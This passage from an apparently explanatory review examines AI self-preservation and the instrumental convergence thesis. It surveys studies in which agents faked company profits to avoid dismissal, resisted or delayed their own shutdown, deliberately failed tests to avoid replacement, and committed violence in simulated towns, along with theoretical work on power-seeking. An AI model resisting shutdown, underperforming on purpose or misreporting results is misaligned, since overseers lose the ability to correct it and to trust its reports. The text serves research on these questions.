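Other experiments threaten an agent with dismissal or deletion instead of hunger. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) warned an agent that it would be dismissed after consecutive losses, then had it report a company's accounts. All four models they tested reported correctly in the two profitable years. By the third year of losses, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 faked a profit in four of five runs, and Qwen3-235B in two. Because the threat was present every year, comparing profitable years with loss-making ones can't show whether the models were trying to avoid dismissal or just tended to please the board.

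Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 written dilemmas and asked for both a public thought and a hidden "inner" one. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful, self-preserving option in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. The second figure is a poor guide to what the model would do, because asking for a secret thought that differs from the public one encourages the model to role-play scheming.

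*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about current models because it is based on what agents did with their tools. A simulated person gives the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, give up access or hand its work to a replacement. Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of cases, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

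The threat of deletion affected how agents behaved. Agents resisted and the required step never happened in 24% of episodes when they faced permanent deletion, compared with 12% when they faced restrictions instead. In a matched pair of scenarios, agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

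But agents often resisted to protect something other than themselves. A coding agent asked to delete itself and its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted cuts to an ordinary tool at least as often as cuts to themselves. Counting all resistance as a wish to survive would overstate that wish.

Zhang and colleagues also found that agents mostly resisted by doing too little. When the agent had to carry out its own shutdown or restriction, it typically agreed and then put the step off or let the episode end. Resistance blocked the change in 82% of cases in these scenarios, but in fewer than half when the change would go ahead unless the agent intervened. Passivity can therefore count as self-preservation in an experiment where an inactive agent stays switched on, and as survival neglect in one where its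 energy falls until it starves.

### Violence and survival in Emergence AI's towns

Attacks didn't help agents stay alive in Emergence AI's simulated towns either. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from its published prompts, rules and logs. They report that the original deaths appear to have been caused by lack of energy and that crime gained the criminals nothing of value. In both the original logs and the rebuilt town, agents also died while they still held credits, so lack of money was not the obstacle for them. Those in the rebuilt town kept working but stopped recharging.

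In the rebuilt town, where every agent ran on a newer Grok model, the violence came partly from an agent's assigned role. In one study, an agent called Anchor committed 827 of 917 crimes. Its profile includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The profile can't be the whole cause, because the original Claude town used the same ten profiles and had no crime. But a model that readily follows such a role can cause widespread violence unrelated to survival.

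The four original single-model towns cover every combination of violence and survival. The crime counts come from Akkil and colleagues.

| | All ten agents survived 15 days | All ten agents died within about a week |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | Gemini 3 Flash (683 crimes) | Grok 4.1 Fast (183 crimes) |
| Peaceful | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (no crimes) | GPT-5-mini (2 crimes) |

If the Grok town lasted four days, as reported, it had about 46 crimes a day, roughly the same rate as the Gemini town, where every agent survived. With one published run per town, the table can't show how often violence and survival occur together, but it shows that neither requires the other. Researchers therefore have to measure aggression and self-preservation separately.

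## What passive and aggressive agents show about instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, including their own survival. An agent that lets its energy run out may be a counterexample, and one that kills for energy may be a confirmation, depending on what the claim predicts and for which agents.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

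Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, including a drive to protect themselves from harm. He used "drives" differently from Hull, to mean tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", even in a system with a harmless goal.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and standard wording. Bostrom argued that some means would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have no urge to file a tax return, but they file one because not filing would interfere with other things they want. Similarly, an agent that values only counting grains of sand has a reason to stay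 active, because it can't count when it is inactive.

Bostrom's argument that agents will try to survive applies only if their goals extend into the future. He makes an exception for software that can copy itself, since it may not need to preserve any particular copy. He also expects smarter agents to be more likely to notice that survival is useful, so a less capable one might miss it.

### A theorem about staying alive

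In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis for agents in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a fixed number of states. The next state depends only on the current state, the agent's action and chance. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

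For example, suppose an agent can recharge and then spend the rest of an unlimited run in the library or the square, or it can let its energy run out and stay off forever. Its goal is the highest average reward per turn, so only the state it ends up in matters. The table shows every way to assign rewards of 0, 1 and 5 to the three states.

| Reward for being off | Reward for the library | Reward for the square | Best place to end up |
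|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | Square |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | Library |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | Square |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | Library |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | Off |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | Off |

Staying alive is best in four of the six cases. If a living agent had k places to stay, and all the rewards were different, staying alive would be best in this share of cases:

k / (k + 1)

With one place to stay, the share is half. With nine, it is 90%.

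Turner and colleagues prove that, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them favour avoiding a given dead end as favour ending up in it. They apply this to Pac-Man, where a player who dies is stuck on the final screen, while one who lives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Counted this way, most reward functions favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's score.

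They also define the power an agent has in a state s:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward from s onwards under an optimal policy, R(s) is the reward for s itself, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, because it gets whatever reward that state gives. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

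The result about dead ends applies to agents that value distant rewards as much as immediate ones. An agent with a short horizon may have no reason to survive. At turn 18, the invented surveyor could work for two more turns and die, or spend three turns walking home, recharging and walking back before resuming work. If each turn of work is worth 1 and the other turns are worth nothing, going home is better only if the surveyor's discount factor is above about 0.76.

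Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than an arbitrary one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond optimal agents and Markov decision processes to any decision procedure that depends on the expected utility of outcomes (the value of each outcome, weighted by its probability). The extension doesn't cover a language model agent that is only repeating its earlier actions, because that agent's decisions don't depend on expected utility.

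### Objections and replies

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Staying alive also takes time. The surveyor spends 3 turns in every 20 walking home, recharging and walking back, so it works 85% of the time. If a turn of work is worth 1, dying would be better only for a goal that gives a turn of being off a value above 0.85. The surveyor's role gives being off no value, so the time it spends staying alive is far too little to justify dying.

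Gallow also considers what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. In a single choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is dying. In a series of choices, it is biased towards options that leave it more choices later. This resembles the result for the library and the square, but Gallow points out that a bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival.

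His example is an agent that can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. If there are up to ten rounds, the agent has eleven possible plans, and ten of them begin with playing. An agent that was equally likely to favour any plan would probably play, although its chance of surviving all ten rounds if it played them would be only 16%. An agent with a long task to finish would stop immediately. The example depends on random desires including desires about the game itself, and few real tasks would involve those.

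*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis. Tarsney compares situations by the range of results an agent could bring about. A dead agent can't influence anything, so only one result is available to it. A living agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing, and it has other options. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose survival than death. Tarsney admits that this argument involves some idealization, but it fits a world with a survival need quite well. An agent that has just recharged can still do nothing until its energy runs out, so recharging uses up only a credit and a few turns.

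Tarsney also proves that no such ranking can cover every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 50% and leaves the others at about 17% each. An agent that wants to avoid a single disaster should take the first option, which raises its chance of avoiding it from 83% to 100%. An agent that wants a single prize should take the second, which raises its chance of winning from 33% to 50%. The thesis can therefore rank survival above death without predicting which of two ways of surviving an agent will choose, such as saving credits or spending time on a pitch for more.

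Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting reward functions at all. He imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In his example, Dreamland has nine rooms where the agent can only count sheep, and the only places outside it are the library and the square. Ending up in Dreamland would then be best in 9 of 11 cases. A defender of the theorem could accept that most agents would go there, but then designers could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would value all nine rooms about equally, but that would mean the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

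Thorstad adds that we can learn little about an agent's actual reward function from what most reward functions favour. Most ways of reshuffling a kind person's values would lead them to rob an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but this doesn't make their kindness a matter of luck. Tarsney's argument is compatible with this, since he does not claim that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random.

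These objections are serious for predictions about future agents whose goals nobody knows. They matter less in Emergence AI's town, where the prompt includes each agent's role, so an analyst can check whether survival serves that role, without counting reward functions.

### The conditional claim and the empirical claim

Thorstad and Gallow both separate what would help an agent from what it will do. Testing the instrumental convergence thesis on language model agents also requires separating two predictions about what agents will do. The conditional prediction is that an agent that competently pursues a lasting goal will tend to preserve itself. The empirical prediction is that present agents tend to preserve themselves by default.

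*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained agents will tend to seek power, but only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". The theory applies even less directly to a role in a prompt than to a training reward, because nobody trained GPT-5-mini to map Emergence AI's town. Bostrom notes that a goal may count as an agent's own only if it is integrated with the way the agent makes decisions. If a role affects how an agent writes but not what it does from day to day, the agent may not have the goal that the role describes.

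The goal also has to last. Bostrom argues that agents will try to keep their goals, because an agent that loses a goal is less likely to achieve it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, arguing that abandoning a goal does not in itself make an agent irrational about how to achieve it. If that is right, an agent could give up its role on day 3 and let its energy run out on day 7 without reasoning badly about how to achieve its goals. Its death would not contradict the conditional claim, because it no longer had a goal that required it to live.

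### What a dead agent forfeits

If an agent's role is to publish discoveries for 15 days and it dies at the end of day 7, it loses eight days of work. At a steady rate of publication, that is 53% of its potential output. Recharging would have been worthwhile even if it took half the agent's time, because the agent would still have had 7.5 days to publish instead of seven.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. For this case, it is enough to say that an action promotes a goal if it raises the chance of achieving it. Staying alive does this because it gives an agent some chance of publishing on day 12, which it would not have if it died.

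The same reasoning applies to almost any role in Emergence AI's town. A behaviour analyst, for example, can't study anyone once it has died. Even Kade, whose role encourages gambling with resources, can place more bets by living longer. Recharging may not conflict much with these roles either, because an agent that did its job well would already have much of what it needed for a grant pitch.

The instrumental case for survival has exceptions. An agent that has finished its task no longer needs energy, and one that gives its energy to a more productive colleague may serve a shared goal by dying. Bostrom's exception for copies would apply if another agent took over the same work. None of these exceptions fits the GPT-5-mini town well, because the roles had no natural end and all ten agents died, leaving nobody to take over.

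If those agents had the means to recharge, their deaths suggest they were not competently pursuing their roles over 15 days. This is evidence against the empirical claim, at least for GPT-5-mini in that scaffold, but hardly against the conditional claim, which is about agents that pursue their goals competently.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be competent or not, and that 2% of competent agents and 60% of other agents neglect their survival. If we see an agent neglect its survival, the probability that it was competent falls from 50% to

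(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 3.2%

The death is therefore strong evidence about the agent, but we can't use it to check the 2% figure for competent agents, because we used that figure in the calculation. To check it, we would have to identify competent agents in some other way and count how many of them died.

### What would count against the conditional claim

The instrumental convergence thesis becomes impossible to refute if its defenders count every agent that survives as confirmation and dismiss every agent that dies as incompetent. Researchers can test the thesis only if they define competence without reference to survival, and do so before they know which agents died.

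Researchers could require an agent to show that it plans ahead. For example, it might collect material on day 2 for an article it publishes on day 5, keep appointments it made several days earlier, and save credits for a purchase its role requires. It would also have to answer correctly when asked how to recharge and what happens to its work if it dies. If agents passed these tests but still regularly let their energy run out while they had credits and unfinished work, that would count against the conditional claim.

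A matched task would make the test stronger. Suppose the surveyor also needs a library card that expires every 20 turns. Renewing it takes as many turns and credits as recharging and has to be done just as far ahead, and the prompt gives the card and the energy level equal prominence. An agent without a card can't continue its survey, but it doesn't die. An agent that cares only about the survey therefore has as much reason to renew the card as to recharge.

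| Renews the card | Recharges | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent maintains whatever its task requires |
| Yes | No | A competent agent neglects its survival, contrary to the conditional claim |
| No | Yes | Survival matters to the agent for some reason besides the survey |
| No | No | The agent is bad at maintenance in general |

In the rebuilt version of Emergence AI's town, the agents kept working but stopped recharging, which comes closest to the second row. They may not have been planning ahead. An agent can write a post every day because its history is full of posts, without any plan that its death would interrupt. To conclude that these agents were planning, we would need evidence in the logs that they also looked after other things their work depended on.

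### Whether the attackers were pursuing a means to anything

Aggression needs the same scrutiny as neglect. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which studies a language model at different stages of training, uses a judge prompt that defines instrumental convergence as covering only intermediate goals "that were not explicitly requested". Under this definition, stealing food is not evidence of instrumental convergence when the agent's prompt made avoiding death its top priority, because survival was part of its assignment. Recharging in the Energy Society and in Emergence AI's town is not evidence either, because the prompts there also made staying alive a goal.

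A warning about death makes an agent's survival behaviour hard to interpret. An agent needs the information in the warning to reason about means and ends, but one that only imitates survival stories may respond in the same way.

An agent that lets its energy run out despite a warning and an instruction to live probably wouldn't have done better without them, so prompts of this kind do not weaken evidence of neglect. The deaths in the GPT-5-mini town are therefore stronger evidence against the empirical claim than the survival of the Claude agents is for it.

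Masumori and Ikegami avoided the problem of an explicit survival goal by giving their Sugarscape agents no goal in the main experiments. But without a final goal, an agent's survival can't be a means to anything. The agents that killed their only neighbour had no task that surviving longer would help them complete. Their attacks might reflect valuing survival for its own sake, or imitation of human stories, but they can't show that survival emerged as a means to an end unless the models supplied a goal of their own.

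The treasure test did include a goal, and the models that walked into the poison to pursue it behaved more like pure goal-seekers than those that refused. An agent that cared only about the treasure should have gone if it had any chance of getting through the poison in time, because staying behind guaranteed failure. The refusals, which are usually taken as a sign of self-preservation, suggest that those models gave some weight to survival itself, or to how a frightened character would act.

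The conditional claim doesn't predict aggression in general either. In Emergence AI's town, an agent needs votes to earn credits, so attacking the voters is a poor way to get them. Tarsney points out that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever another suggested, they all have complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek power tend to disempower others.

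Thorstad also notes that many people want money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. The argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity requires AI to behave in this last, extreme way, and he argues that the usual defences of instrumental convergence do not establish that it would. An agent killing one simulated neighbour for energy is very weak evidence for a claim about global power. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused. A model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent, but this one illustrates why a single stated goal may not govern everything a model does.

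### How often current agents act this way unasked

Better evidence comes from changing how useful survival is to an agent's goal. If an agent values survival only as a means to that goal, it should protect itself more when more depends on its survival, and stop when its task is complete. The *SurvAIval* comparison involving a clinic's notes fits this prediction much better than an attack by an agent with no task. But a fair test would let the agent save the notes elsewhere and see whether it still resisted deletion.

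*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents working in a computer terminal would violate instructions when another action, such as preserving themselves, was more useful for a goal. The tasks were realistic and low-stakes to make role-play less likely. They varied, among other things, in how clear the instructions were, whether the agent was monitored, and whether an honest route to the goal was blocked. After adjustment, 86 of 1,680 samples (5.1%) showed this behaviour.

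This suggests that present agents rarely break rules for instrumental reasons in ordinary work, although rare behaviour can still matter when people run very many agents. It doesn't show that agents rarely preserve themselves, because an agent that recharges with permission breaks no rule and so would not count towards the 5.1%.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing an outdated system but argue against its own replacement when the facts are the same. Since the same facts should lead to the same recommendation, this inconsistency could reveal a bias unrelated to usefulness. An agent that forgets to recharge would show no such inconsistency, so this approach can't detect neglect.

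Laboratories have reported that some models interfered with being switched off. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes this behavior to the pursuit of goals rather than a survival instinct.

The empirical claim about instrumental convergence is too broad to be simply true or false. Some agents collect energy without being told to, others let it run out despite being told to survive, and the same model can do either depending on its scaffold and prompt.

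### Whether neglect should fade as models improve

If Bostrom is right that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize what their goals require, neglect of survival goals should become less common as models improve. An agent that can plan a two-week project should also be able to plan when to recharge.

The top models now stay active for the whole year in Vending-Bench 2, although its better tools for notes and reminders may partly explain this. In the trading simulation, most newer models kept to their assigned goal under pressure that made GPT-4o mini drift. These results suggest that models have become better at long-term work, but they aren't direct evidence about neglect because neither test includes a pressing survival need.

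The rebuilt town is evidence against this, because its agents neglected to recharge even though they ran on a newer model than the original Grok agents. One model in one reconstruction can't establish a trend, but it shows that a newer version of a model doesn't necessarily fix the neglect.

More capable models also do not necessarily resist shutdown more. In *SurvAIval*, Gemini 4 Argon resisted far less often than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models may differ in many ways, but developers can train models to accept being switched off, and Omohundro's original claim made an exception for drives that designers deliberately counteract. Future agents could therefore become both better at keeping themselves running during a task and more willing to stop when an operator tells them to.

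To measure the trend, researchers would have to run successive models from the same company in the same world, with the same prompt and enough runs to compare them. They should also let each agent continue after it finishes its task. If newer models recharged reliably while they had work to do and then let their energy run out, neglect would have declined for the reason Bostrom gives. If they kept recharging with nothing left to do, the improvement would have come at least partly from a habit of staying alive or from valuing survival itself.
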